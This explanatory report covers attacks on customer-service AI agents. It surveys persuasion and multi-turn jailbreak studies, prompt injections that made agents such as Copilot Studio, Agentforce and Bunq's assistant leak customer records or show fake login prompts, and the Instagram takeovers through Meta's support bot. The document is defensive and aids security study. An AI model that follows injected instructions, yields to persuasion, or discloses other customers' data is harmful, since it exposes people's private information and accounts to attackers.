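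This group of attacks produced 111 of the 130 forbidden payments in the multi-turn runs. Uchibeke's company makes a product that blocks such payments, so the result calls for some care, but the count is based on payments actually executed, not on anyone's judgement of the transcripts. Claims of authority succeeded 13 times, which suggests that current models are much better at rejecting a customer's claimed rank than an apparent record that a check has already taken place.

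### Small agreements and persuasion

Sometimes the model's earlier agreements lead it to accept a claim it had rejected, even though nothing in the record is lost or forged. Salespeople call this the foot in the door. A person who has granted a small request becomes more likely to grant a larger one.

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested this and other classic persuasion techniques on GPT-4o mini. Across 28,000 conversations, the techniques raised compliance with objectionable requests from 33.4% to 72.1%. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test on three newer models that reason before they answer (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash). Across 126,000 conversations, compliance with requests for help making regulated drugs rose from 35.3% to 51.3%.

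For each of seven techniques, the researchers wrote a prompt that used it and a control prompt that did not. They ran every combination of model, substance and prompt 500 times. The table shows four of the seven techniques.

| Technique | Control | With the technique |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment (a milder related request first) | 47% | 83% |
| Unity (a shared identity) | 23% | 45% |
| Authority | 25% | 35% |
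| Liking (praise) | 19% | 26% |

Commitment had the largest effect, and it is the only technique that uses an earlier turn in the published examples. Authority, the technique closest to a false claim of rank, had a much smaller effect. This fits the pattern so far, in which a title alone has little effect compared with the turns leading up to the request.

But the 36-point gain may come from the model continuing a pattern rather than from commitment in the human sense. In the published example, the control conversation had no earlier exchange, while the other version included a question and a full, helpful answer, a pattern that a model trained to continue text may repeat. A control with an equally long but unrelated exchange would help separate the two explanations. Meincke and colleagues also warn against ranking the techniques, because the effects depended heavily on how they worded each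 one. They chose substances that the models only sometimes refused to help with, which leaves more room for persuasion than a request that a model always refuses.

Reasoning before answering does not make a model immune, though it may help a good deal. The newer models sometimes noted in their reasoning that the user was trying to flatter them, yet all three complied more often under every technique. In *Proprietary Problems*, a report from the network company Cisco, Conley and Chang (2026) tested xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off and then on. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 88% of the time without reasoning and 43% with it.

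It is less certain whether small agreements work as well on a customer-service agent, because looking up an address, unlike giving drug instructions, is part of its normal work. The attack could be easier because the agent has not been trained to avoid giving out addresses, or harder because it has a specific rule about whose address it may give. In the retailer's chat, the small agreements would be to answer a general question about the region, then to call the user by a friendly name, and then to look up the address. Each step is small, and only the lookup breaks the rule.

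Abbas and Xu's experiment follows the same pattern. Writing a test is a modest request, and the three models that accepted the user's claim had all agreed to it. Claude refused to write the test, so it never judged any answers. ChatGPT agreed to write it but still rejected the claim at the end, so agreeing to an early request does not always lead to acceptance.

### Drift from the operator's instructions

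A long conversation may make a model less likely to follow its instructions, even if nobody is trying to persuade it of anything. In Kariyappa and Suh's language test, eight unrelated exchanges with no flattery or false claims made Gemma 4 stop following its operator's instruction. That instruction was about language, though, and a model may follow a privacy rule for longer.

*SafeDialBench* (2025), a set of safety tests built from multi-turn dialogues, reports a similar decline. Safety scores stayed steady for three or four turns and then fell sharply, which the paper attributes to harmless-looking turns that gradually shift the context until the model crosses a threshold. The same drop could appear if the dialogues tended to reach their harmful request at about that point. Telling these explanations apart would require asking the same question at different points in the dialogue, as Kariyappa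 and Suh did.

In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) removed the attacker's earliest messages from multi-turn jailbreaks and ran the rest in a new chat. On average, about half of the messages were enough to regain the same progress. This is evidence against steady erosion as the main cause, at least in these tests, because an attack that wore the model down a little each turn should need its whole history. The attacker may still have needed the missing turns to find out what to ask later. An impostor who has learned what works on the retailer's agent in a long chat may therefore be able to repeat it in a much shorter one.

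### More turns or more tries?

A sceptic could explain much of this without any appeal to persuasion or drift. Each turn gives the attacker another try, and anyone who tries often enough will eventually get lucky. If one try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

The term (1 − *p*)^*k* is the chance that all *k* attempts fail. If an agent resists 95% of attempts (*p* = 5%) and an attacker makes 20 (*k* = 20), that chance is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the attacker succeeds at least once about 64% of the time.

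The multiplication is valid only if the tries are independent and equally likely to succeed, and neither condition is guaranteed. Within one chat, the attacker reads each refusal and adjusts, which raises the chance of success on the next try. But the refusal also stays in the model's input and may lead it to refuse again. If the attacker starts a new chat, the refusal is no longer in the input, but the attacker can still use what they learned from it.

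An average success rate can also hide large differences between attacks. Suppose that 5 messages in 100 always work and the other 95 never do. Sending each message 20 times would still succeed for only 5% of them, not the 64% expected if every message had a 5% chance on each try. If half of the messages work 10% of the time and the rest never work, 20 tries would succeed for 44% of them. Real attacks seem to be very uneven. In Uchibeke's data, which includes both single-message and multi-turn runs, 24 of 790 contest sessions accounted for all 140 forbidden payments, and one session accounted for 67 of them.

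The best-known figures supporting the claim that multi-turn attacks work better than single messages come from two Cisco reports. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight open models. Attacks succeeded 13% of the time on average with a single message and 64% of the time in conversations of five to ten turns. They describe this as a two- to tenfold increase, although their figures for individual models range from about 1.7 to 8.5 times. They tried each single message only once and left repeated tries for future research. Conley and Chang later compared single messages and conversations on 15 commercial models, again without matching the number of tries.

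Rearranging the formula gives *k*, the number of independent tries that would produce the multi-turn rate. If *S* is the success rate for single messages and *M* the rate for conversations, then *k* = ln(1 − *M*) / ln(1 − *S*). The first four rows below use figures from Conley and Chang, and the last two use figures from Chang and colleagues.

| Model | Single message | Conversation | Tries needed |
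|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 12.7% | 86.2% | 15 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 15.3% | 25.9% | 2 |

Most of these numbers are close to the length of an ordinary conversation, so extra tries could account for much of the gap, but Qwen3-32B would need more tries than its conversations usually had turns. Because attacks vary in difficulty, the true numbers are probably higher than those in the table, which makes extra tries a somewhat weaker explanation.

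Attacks on three Amazon models succeeded 26 to 35 percentage points less often in conversations than in single messages. Extra tries cannot lower an attacker's chances, so the two halves of the test must have differed in some other way, most likely in how hard the prompts were to resist. The Cisco figures show that a model's score on single messages is a bad guide to its behaviour in conversation, but they don't show why, so they are poor evidence for either side.

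Studies that hold the number of tries fixed are more useful. *MultiBreak* (2026) gave single messages and conversations one try each at the same harmful aims, and the conversations succeeded more often. But the single messages all came from one automatic generator, and a stronger one might narrow the gap. *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024) found nearly the same average success rates in older models, 21.0% for single prompts and 24.1% for conversations. The attacks that succeeded often differed between the two formats, though this varied by model. Against Claude 3 Opus, 42% of the successful attacks worked only as conversations, while every conversation that worked on GPT-3.5 also worked as a single prompt.

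*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to settling whether multi-turn jailbreaks work only because they allow more attempts. The study capped the number of turns and retries for several multi-turn methods. Some methods lost up to about 36 percentage points, so much of their apparent strength had come from more tries. Others barely changed. The explanation therefore fits some methods fairly well but is false as a general rule.

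In Uchibeke's contest, each run of the false-records attack replayed a fixed series of messages, so the attacker could not adapt. The success rate still rose from 0.2% for the last message alone to 7.7% for the whole series. Matching that rise by repetition would take about 40 independent tries. This estimate is rough because the 0.2% figure is based on a single payment, but the earlier messages do seem to have contributed something that repetition would not.

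The retailer's customer has both advantages, and they call for different responses. If each chat independently has a 5% chance of success, a customer who can open only three has a 14% chance overall, compared with 64% for one who can open 20. Limiting attempts would therefore substantially reduce the chance of succeeding by luck. It would do very little against a customer whose claim loses its "unverified" mark in the first handoff, because that attack may need only one try.

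## How customer data leaves through the chat

The retailer's agent sent another person's record to the attacker, who was posing as an administrator, in an ordinary chat reply. The attacker needed no further trick because a chat reply goes to whoever asked the question.

In customer service, the attacker can be the person chatting with the agent, whereas much of the writing on data theft from language models assumes that the attacker is outside the conversation. Willison, in *41 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, argues that such a theft needs three things: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker can write, and a way to send data out. A retailer's agent provides all three to anyone who opens a chat, because it has to look up private data, read what customers type and write back to them. Willison generally recommends removing the way to send data out, because it is the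 easiest to remove, but the retailer can't do that when its agent has to reply to customers.

| Route | What it relies on | Who receives the data | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's record in a plain reply | A tool that returns any record the model requests | The chat user | Test agent on a commercial platform |
| Tools, source names and instructions, then the contents | An agent that describes its own set-up | Whoever wrote to the agent | Live chatbot for the set-up, test agent for the contents |
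| Small pieces | Checks that judge each message alone | The chat user | Laboratory |
| Rewording or encoding | Safeguards that look for certain words or formats | The attacker, inside or outside the chat | Demonstration on a commercial coding tool |
| Yes-or-no answers | An agent that discusses data it will not show | The chat user | Laboratory |
| Transcripts and emails | Copies that leave the chat | Anyone who can open the copy, or the email's recipient | A real company's exposed transcripts |
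| Links and images | A screen that loads web addresses the model wrote | An outsider | Researchers' attacks on commercial products |

The Instagram account takeovers of 2026 were real attacks, but they gave the attackers control of accounts. The evidence that records can be stolen through an agent comes almost entirely from researchers. Several of them built their own agent on a commercial platform and filled it with invented data. Their tests show that the platform allows the attack, but a company's own agent might have protections that the researchers' agents lacked.

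### Another customer's record in a plain reply

*Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a travel agent that the security company Tenable built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for making agents without writing code. Tenable gave the agent a tool that fetches one reservation by number, expecting this to limit each customer to a single record. When the team asked for reservations 23 to 25, the agent called the tool three times and returned all three in one message, including the (invented) credit card details. The request contained no injected instructions. The tool did not check whether a reservation belonged to the person asking, and because the numbers were sequential, an attacker could have requested other customers' reservations the same way.

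An agent can also disclose a stranger's record when nobody is attacking it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, took 87 tasks from Yao and colleagues' retail test and, for each customer, added another with the same name and postal code. The original lookup tool returns only the first match. When the added customer came first in the database, 13 models revealed some of that person's data in about 92% of conversations and changed the wrong account in about a quarter. Two of the newest models, tested on 40 of the tasks, changed the wrong account in about a fifth.

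Returning both matches showed the models that there were two customers, but they still revealed the namesake's data in 30 to 39% of conversations, often because they had opened both profiles to tell them apart. Hiding part of each street address reduced this to 8%. However, the models then read out the partly hidden addresses so that the customer could pick one, which revealed the namesake's street in 64% of the conversations where this was possible. A deliberate impostor would get another customer's data more easily than these honest customers did, since the retail policy accepts a name and postal code as identification.

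### Requests that models do not refuse

*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a model refuses direct requests for confidential data. The Salesforce researchers filled a real Salesforce system with synthetic records for two imaginary companies. They reported confidentiality results for the company that sells to other businesses, which had 29,101 records. Its 240 test questions were split equally among other customers' private details, internal figures and confidential company knowledge. The right answer was always to refuse, and GPT-4o judged whether the agent had refused or at least indicated that the information was confidential.

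With the standard instructions, none of the nine models refused more than 7 of the 240 questions. Huang and colleagues then added an explicit rule against disclosing sensitive information. The table shows the refusal rates for five of the models.

| Model | No rule, one message | Rule, one message | Rule, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 62.9% | 47.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1% | 37.5% | 28.8% |
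| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 34.2% | 26.7% |
| o1 | 0.4% | 24.2% | 17.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.0% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

The near-zero refusal rates in the first column mostly show that models in 2025 did not apply a confidentiality rule on their own when their instructions left it out. They do not imply a leak rate of nearly 100%, because a model that searched for a record and found nothing also counted as failing to refuse, and these models completed only 7 to 39% of the ordinary customer-facing tasks.

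The last column is more worrying for a company that has written the rule. The simulated customers in those conversations gave the details of their request a little at a time, without attacking persistently, and four of the five models still refused less often. Huang and colleagues suggest that the rule loses prominence as the agent concentrates on the conversation, the kind of drift that Kariyappa and Suh measured. Some models also completed fewer tasks with the rule in place. Gemini 2.5 Pro's completion rate on customer-facing tasks fell from 38.8% to 33.1%, although GPT-4o-mini's did not change and Llama 4 Maverick's rose slightly.

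### Passwords withheld, addresses disclosed

When models do withhold data, they seem to go by how sensitive it sounds. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence. It tested a fictitious banking agent on 16 ordinary tasks for an honest customer, such as handling payments and summarizing statements. The researchers hid an instruction in the material the agent read, telling it to email some of the customer's personal data to an outsider. This was an indirect injection, with the customer as the victim.

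The researchers wrote four versions of the instruction. One asked for ordinary personal data such as the account balance and address, one asked only for the password, and two asked for the password along with one or two other items. They tested six models, and on average the attack succeeded about 20% of the time.

Results varied sharply around the average, depending on the type of data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sent out data in 93% of trials when the instruction did not mention a password. When the instruction asked for the password alone, the attack failed every time on every model except Llama 4. When asked for a balance, an address and a password together, models often sent the balance and address but responded that sharing the password would be a security risk.

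Requesting the password together with other data also weakened the protection. When the instruction asked for the password and one other item, only GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 4 ever revealed the password, in 19% and 13% of trials respectively. With two other items, most of the models revealed it at least occasionally. Tests with other highly sensitive data gave similar results.

Refusing to disclose data based on its type works well for passwords, which a customer-service agent should rarely repeat to anybody, but not for addresses, which it has to give to the right customer.

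Alizadeh and colleagues later added 32 tasks and tested GPT-4o on all 48. The attack succeeded about 15% of the time. It succeeded more often when the customer's task involved account information or authentication, as much customer-service work does, perhaps because the hidden instruction then resembled the task. Two of the four defences they tried, using an injection detector and repeating the customer's request after each tool call, had stopped every attack on the original 16 tasks, but neither did so on the larger set. All six models are now old and the attacks were simple, so the difference between passwords and addresses is a better guide to current agents than the percentages are.

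### From a list of tools to a customer database

In October 2024 Microsoft released a video of a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio. The agent monitored an inbox for customers' requests, looked up each customer's history and emailed the right consultant, all without human involvement. Researchers at Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, built a simplified replica and attacked it.

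The first part of Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes the replica. It had a file listing each account's representative, and it had tools for reading Salesforce records and sending email. An email from anyone to the inbox started the agent. The researchers connected it to a Salesforce test system, so they exposed no real customer records (Mitchell, 2025, *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*).

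The attack used four kinds of emailed request. Two were meant to reveal the names of the agent's sources and tools, and the other two used those names to get at the data. The first request got the agent to send back the names of its knowledge sources. A slightly altered version then got it to list its tools, including an internal Copilot Studio tool that searches those sources.

In the second part of Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, the third email named the file of account representatives and asked for its contents. The agent replied with the entire file, which had about ten rows in this replica. Zenity estimates that one email could hold about 100 rows. The fourth email named the Salesforce tool and asked for customer records. The agent sent back dozens of complete records, as many as would fit in the message, and no employee saw or approved any of the exchange.

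The agent did not have to remember the first two emails, because the attacker put the names into the later ones. Limiting conversation length would therefore not have stopped this attack.

Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed it in March, issued a fix on 24 April and paid an $8,000 reward, rating the flaw as critical. Microsoft did not explain the fix, but the researchers concluded from their own tests that it was mainly a classifier that blocks injected instructions before they reach the agent. Their emails no longer worked, but they expected differently worded ones to work. A classifier also does not reduce the agent's over-broad access, so any email that gets past it can do the same damage.

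A similar attack appeared a year later. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that text entered in a SharePoint form could make a Copilot agent email customer data to an attacker. Text entered in a public sales enquiry form could make Salesforce's Agentforce do much the same. Both companies issued patches. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) credits Capsule Security with both discoveries. Capsule's attacks used forms, whereas Zenity's used an inbox.

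It is unclear how many other agents are exposed. *Pwn the Enterprise*, a newsletter summary of Zenity's research, reports that the team found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet. Mitchell describes all of them as wide open to similar attacks, but neither account mentions any attempt to break into them, and finding an agent does not show that an attacker could extract its data.

Researchers have carried out the first half of this sequence on live customer-service chatbots. *From Recon to Full System Prompt Exfiltration*, Akdag's poster at the hacking conference DEF CON 34, describes a five-stage attack on a company's support chatbot. The company's bug-bounty rules permitted the attack. With only a web browser and no login, the attacker obtained the chatbot's complete instructions, details of the infrastructure behind it and the definitions of its internal tools. Each stage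 exploited a different design failure. The poster's abstract does not list customer records among the results.

Pen Test Partners, a British security firm, extracted internal information from Eurostar's chatbot. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the chatbot was not connected to sensitive customer data, so the attack could not reach it. The chatbot also let users alter earlier messages in the conversation. In an agent that could read customer records, the same weakness might let an attacker insert a false record of an identity check.

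Instructions and tool definitions contain no customer data, and some companies may reasonably accept their disclosure. Their value to an attacker depends on what the tools allow. An attacker who learns from a definition that a lookup accepts any customer number knows exactly what to ask for next, but the definition is of little use if the tool takes the number from the login session. Tenable's agent also listed its tools once the researchers presented the request as instructions, but they could have asked for reservations 23 to 25 without the list.

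### Small pieces over several turns

An agent that refuses to give out a whole record may still answer several narrow questions about it. Promptfoo's *Enterprise Multi-Turn Data Exfiltration* (2025) summarizes research on this method against assistants that search company documents. Each question has an innocent purpose, such as checking a display or restoring a damaged sentence. The attacker's goal shows only across the whole sequence, so the method relies on safeguards that judge one message at a time. The summary gives no success rates, so it is evidence that the method exists but not of how well it works.

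*CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2026) measures disclosure in longer conversations. In the test, an AI assistant plans a trip, a house purchase or an insurance package for a simulated user. The assistant can read the user's emails, finances and medical history, and it negotiates with a service provider's agent. That agent helps with the plan but also tries to obtain private details, giving a plausible reason for each request. The attacks usually come in the second or third turn, after the two agents have made some progress together.

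The test has 611 of these privacy attacks, each aimed at a specific piece of information. Another model checked whether the assistant had revealed it, and a human check of 80 of those judgements found no errors. On the travel tasks, attacks succeeded 89% of the time against GPT-5, 67% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 56% against Claude Sonnet 4 and 28% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models that made the most complete plans tended to leak more, probably because they were more inclined to do what the other side asked.

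Details relevant to the task leaked much more often than unrelated ones. In the insurance tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 disclosed 94% of the details that were useful for the task but that it should have shared only in general terms, 83% of those that were related but unnecessary, and 58% of those unrelated to insurance. Health information leaked in 96% of the insurance attacks that sought it and in half of the real estate attacks that did. Telling Gemini 2.5 Pro to consider whether each disclosure was necessary reduced its leak rate on the travel tasks, but only to 44%.

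The result only partly applies to customer service. The assistant in *CONVERSE* holds one person's data and has good reason to share some of it with the provider, while the retailer's agent holds every customer's data and has no reason to share one customer's with another. The other party in *CONVERSE* is also an AI agent. *The Interlocutor Effect* (2026), which tested four models on 222 scenarios involving personal records, reports that models leak more to agents than to humans, so the rates might be lower with a human customer. These figures also don't measure how much the extra turns contributed, because Gomaa and colleagues did not compare them with the same requests made in a single message.

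The finding about relevance probably carries over, because a dishonest customer can choose a topic that makes the request seem relevant. Asking for a stranger's address looks odd in a conversation about a refund but normal in one about a misdelivered parcel.

### Reworded answers and yes-or-no answers

A filter on the agent's replies may look for a 16-digit card number or an email address. The same information gets past the filter if the agent spells the number out in words, translates it or encodes it. This works when the model can convert data into more forms than the filter can recognize.

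Safeguards inside the model have a similar weakness. Willison describes an attack by Zenity on Cursor, a coding tool. Models often refuse to steal access keys, so Zenity planted a support ticket that gave the key a harmless nickname and described what it looked like. Cursor followed the ticket's instructions at least some of the time. Alizadeh and colleagues found that the word "password" made models more cautious. Avoiding the word would plausibly make them less cautious, but the researchers did not test this.

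The attacker can also get the agent to send data under the wrong label. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) includes a test in which an agent is told to use the customer's social security number wherever it needs a phone number. A check based only on the field name would treat the social security number as a phone number.

With yes-or-no answers there is nothing for such a filter to find, because the reply contains none of the protected data. If a piece of information has *N* equally likely values, an attacker can identify it with

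log₂ *N* questions, rounded up,

since each answer can rule out half of the remaining values. The last four digits of a card have 10,000 possible values and take 14 questions. A date of birth within an 80-year range takes 15, and a ten-digit phone number takes 34. This assumes that the agent answers every question correctly. If each answer had a 95% chance of being right, all 15 answers about the date of birth would be right only 46% of the time.

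A long interrogation like this would also look odd in a support chat, so single confirmations are probably the greater danger. Someone who already suspects where a former partner lives needs only one "yes", and even a carefully designed identity check can give it. Zhao and colleagues tested a lookup that returned no account until the customer supplied the right street. It protected the namesake completely when the customer was honest but, as they note, it returns the account to anyone who knows the street. It would also confirm the street to someone who guessed it correctly.

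An agent can reveal a fact through its actions without stating it. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* includes a test in which the agent calls one tool if the user has diabetes and another if not, so anyone who can see which tool ran learns the diagnosis. Similarly, a support agent that transfers a caller to the debt-collection team might reveal that the account holder is in debt.

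### Transcripts and emailed replies

Data that the agent properly showed to the right customer can still leak from a copy of the conversation. In *Lessons From A Chatbot Incident*, Fowler describes finding three publicly accessible databases with about 3.7 million records from Sears Home Services, an American repair business. They included chat transcripts and call recordings, with customers' names, addresses, emails and phone numbers. The exposure required no prompt injection, because anyone who found the databases could read them.

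Agents also make copies of customer data themselves. In one *DUMA-Bench* task, the agent closes a support ticket and must keep personal data out of the resolution note. In another, someone invokes a regulator to demand a customer's full file, and the agent must remove the protected fields before sending it. A note written for colleagues can reach a customer if the ticket system displays it. Willison reports that the security company Cato demonstrated this kind of leak in Atlassian software. An outsider submitted a support ticket containing hidden instructions. When an employee used an AI tool on the ticket, the tool acted with the employee's access and posted internal data in a reply the outsider could read.

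Email lets an attacker choose where the data goes, as Zenity did. An attacker may also be able to change the addresses the company has on file. *Pwn the Enterprise* describes an attack on Salesforce's Einstein assistant that began with text planted through a public support form. When an employee asked about open cases, the text made the assistant replace every contact's email address with one the attacker controlled. The company's later messages to its customers would then have gone to the attacker first. No data leaves during the attack itself, so a check on the assistant's replies would miss it. Salesforce told the researchers it was working on a fix.

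### Links and images when the chat user is the victim

If an attacker plants instructions in a record and an honest employee or customer later asks the agent about that record, the reply appears on that person's screen, where the attacker can't see it. The attacker therefore needs another way to get the data.

An attacker can plant text that makes the model include an image in its reply and write private data into the image's web address. When the victim's browser loads the image, it sends a request containing the data to the attacker's server, which records it. The victim may notice nothing. A link works the same way, but the victim has to click it. Customers who attack the agent themselves gain nothing from this method, because it only sends their own server what they can already read on the screen.

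In an attack called ForcedLeak, which Willison describes, Noma Security put instructions into a Salesforce form for sales enquiries. When an employee asked Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agent, about the enquiry, it collected the email addresses of other potential customers and put them into the web address of an image. Salesforce allowed images only from a list of trusted domains, but one of those domains had expired, so Noma bought it. Salesforce then corrected the list and stopped the agent from producing links to untrusted sites.

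EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot by Aim Labs, got past a similar block. Copilot filtered links and images written in the usual format but not in a less common one, and a trusted Microsoft domain would forward requests to other sites. In 2026 Microsoft patched another leak in the same product. According to eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, its malicious links also pointed to genuine Microsoft domains. Blocking links and images is worthwhile, but a single insecure site on the trusted list can still let customer data out.

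An attacker can also use the assistant to trick customers into giving up their own data. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test on a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. They sent an account holder €0.02 and wrote instructions in the payment description. When the account holder asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and displayed a fake request to log in again.

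The message appeared inside the bank's app and could refer to the customer's real transactions, so it would have been far more convincing than an ordinary phishing email. An attacker would have received whatever the customer then typed into the false login page. Bunq's filter for injected instructions caught an obvious injection but missed one that resembled normal payment text. The demonstration was controlled, and the researchers confirmed with Bunq that its changes had fixed the problem.

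## Establishing who the customer is outside the conversation

In spring 2026, attackers used Meta's customer-service agent to take over thousands of Instagram accounts. Meta (2026) had launched the agent in March, promising that it would resolve account problems "from start to finish".

404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* describes a video of an attacker asking the assistant, in one short, polite message, to link the target's account to a new email address. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the assistant then sent that address a one-time code that let the attacker reset the password. The attacker's connection appeared to come from near the owner's home. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) suggests the assistant relied on location when deciding whether to help.

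The targets included the Obama White House, the cosmetics chain Sephora and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. The attackers also took short usernames and claimed that some of them could be resold for more than half a million dollars in total.

The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected. It gives 17 April as the date of the breach, 31 May as the date of its discovery, and 19 June as the date for notifying users. Attackers probably knew of the flaw earlier. GigaLaw's *Hackers Exploit Instagram Bug to Change Passwords for 34,000 Accounts*, which summarizes New York Times reporting, says a group of hackers discovered it in March, at least two months before Meta did.

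Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general about 37 users in the state, says the company counted people whose password someone had reset through the tool, who had not enabled two-factor authentication, and whose account an outsider had probably entered. Meta calls the count an upper bound because some of the logins may have been the owners' own. The larger figure of about 34,000 comes from internal documents. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) says it covers all affected accounts, of which attackers compromised roughly 20,000. For some of the others, the reset may have worked but the login did not.

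Anyone who got into an account could have read the owner's private messages, email address, phone number and date of birth, and could have reached linked services. Meta said it did not know what personal information, if any, the attackers had accessed.

On the day it discovered the attacks, Meta disabled the recovery tool and cancelled the reset links it had issued. It also required a security check before anyone could use a potentially affected account. Its other AI support products stayed on. The New York Times' *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (2026) quotes an internal decision to pause only one experiment, "IG Forgot Password Chat". The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that more users lost access the day after Meta's spokesman called the issue fixed, though attackers may have obtained some of those accounts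 earlier.

Reports conflicted on whether the attackers could get past two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity after the password, such as a code from the owner's phone. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reported that they bypassed it. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, wrote that changing the email address let them complete it, and Android Authority reported a researcher's claim to have lost an account with it switched on. However, Meta's letter states that attackers could log in only if the owner had not enabled it. The attackers said much the same, and Engadget corrected its article to say that they reset passwords on protected accounts but did not get in. The second factor seems to have worked because resetting the password did not remove it.

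Beyond Meta's notices to state attorneys general, there is little public sign of official action over the takeovers.

### Was the chatbot tricked?

Most reporters described a chatbot that was fooled by a simple request. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, wrote that hackers had "repeatedly tricked" it into giving them control. Meta said the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", but a bug in "a separate code path" meant the system didn't check whether the email address belonged to the account. It therefore sent password reset links to unfamiliar addresses instead of rejecting them.

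If the reporters are right, the model misjudged a request, and a defender might train or instruct it to be warier. Under Meta's explanation, the model may have had no decision to make, because it passed the address to software that was supposed to reject wrong ones. The defender would then need to repair that software and test it with addresses that don't match.

The chat in the video would look the same in both cases. Meta had an obvious interest in blaming an ordinary bug, since it was keeping its other AI products running. But its explanation fits the conversation fairly well, because the attacker offered no argument, credentials or cover story beyond calling the account their own. Willison (2026) thought the attack hardly qualified as prompt injection, and concluded that a support bot should not be able to hand over an account in one step. It would help to know whether an ordinary web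 form using the same code would have accepted the same request, because if so, the model was incidental to the attack.

A defender can know what to fix without settling this question. Comparing the email address with the one on the account would have stopped the attack even if the model had been completely deceived. Without that comparison, the model would have been the only safeguard, and even the best-trained model could not have told an owner with a new email address from a thief.

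The one-time code proved only that the person in the chat controlled the new address. It didn't show whether that person owned the account, even though it made the exchange look like a security check.

The attackers needed only a short request, so the case also does not show that prolonged persuasion works, and it provides little evidence about attacks in which a model rejects a claim and later accepts it. The takeovers may not even involve conversational false authentication, since by Meta's explanation the model did not have to accept any claim about who was asking.

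### Taking identity from the login

For most requests, a company can establish who the customer is before the chat begins. The customer signs in on the company's login page, and the login system gives their browser a session token, a long random string that is practically impossible to guess. When a message arrives, the company's server looks up the token to find the customer's account. The server then gives the account number to the tools without passing it through the text that the model reads and writes.

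The session therefore still identifies the impostor in the retailer's chat as an ordinary customer, even if the model treats the false identity as real. This protects other customers' records only if the tools' permissions also limit what they return based on the session identity.

Asking for a name and postal code in the chat is a poor substitute for verifying the customer outside the conversation. Those details are enough to find the account, but relatives, former partners and anyone with an old parcel label may also know them.

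A login session shows that someone signed in, but that person could have stolen the password or picked up an unlocked phone. Companies therefore often ask for fresh proof of identity before an especially sensitive action, a practice known as step-up authentication. This takes an honest customer perhaps half a minute each time, so the retailer might reserve it for changes that would help a thief keep control of the account or take money, such as a new email address, password or refund account.

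Some customers have no login because they bought as guests. When they buy, the retailer can email each of them a private link that opens a chat about that order only. Anyone can ask about opening hours or the returns policy without proving who they are, since requiring a login for those questions would annoy customers without improving security.

### Email and telephone

It is much harder to attach a login session to an email or a phone call. The agent receives a sender's address or a caller's number, and may take either as proof of identity. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes what De Ceukelaire, a security researcher, found when he tested such agents over a few weekends. Companies paid more than $50,000 in rewards for the faults he reported. The faults that concern identity fall into the following kinds.

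| Channel | What the system relied on | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | A limit on guesses at a one-time code | The system did not tie the limit firmly to the account |
| Chat | An email address supplied by the customer | Two programs interpreted the same address differently, and one returned another customer's data |
| Email | The sender's address | A sender can falsify it, and a system may check one address but act on another |
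| Email | Genuine mail from the customer's own mailbox | An automatic reply is genuine mail too, although the customer requested nothing |
| Email | Earlier messages quoted in the thread | The sender can invent them, including an approval from staff |
| Telephone | The caller's number | A caller can falsify it |
| Telephone | Answers to security questions | An attacker can guess short answers |
| Telephone | A one-time code | The code may be guessable, or stay the same from one call to the next |

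Hardly any of these faults depend on persuading a model. Most could occur even if the agent were a simple script, because the error is in the software that tells the agent who it is dealing with. A capable agent makes the error more harmful, since it can act on the mistaken identity immediately by opening billing statements or moving money. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire leave most of the companies unnamed and give no failure rates. Their findings are good evidence that these faults exist in working systems, but not of how common they are.

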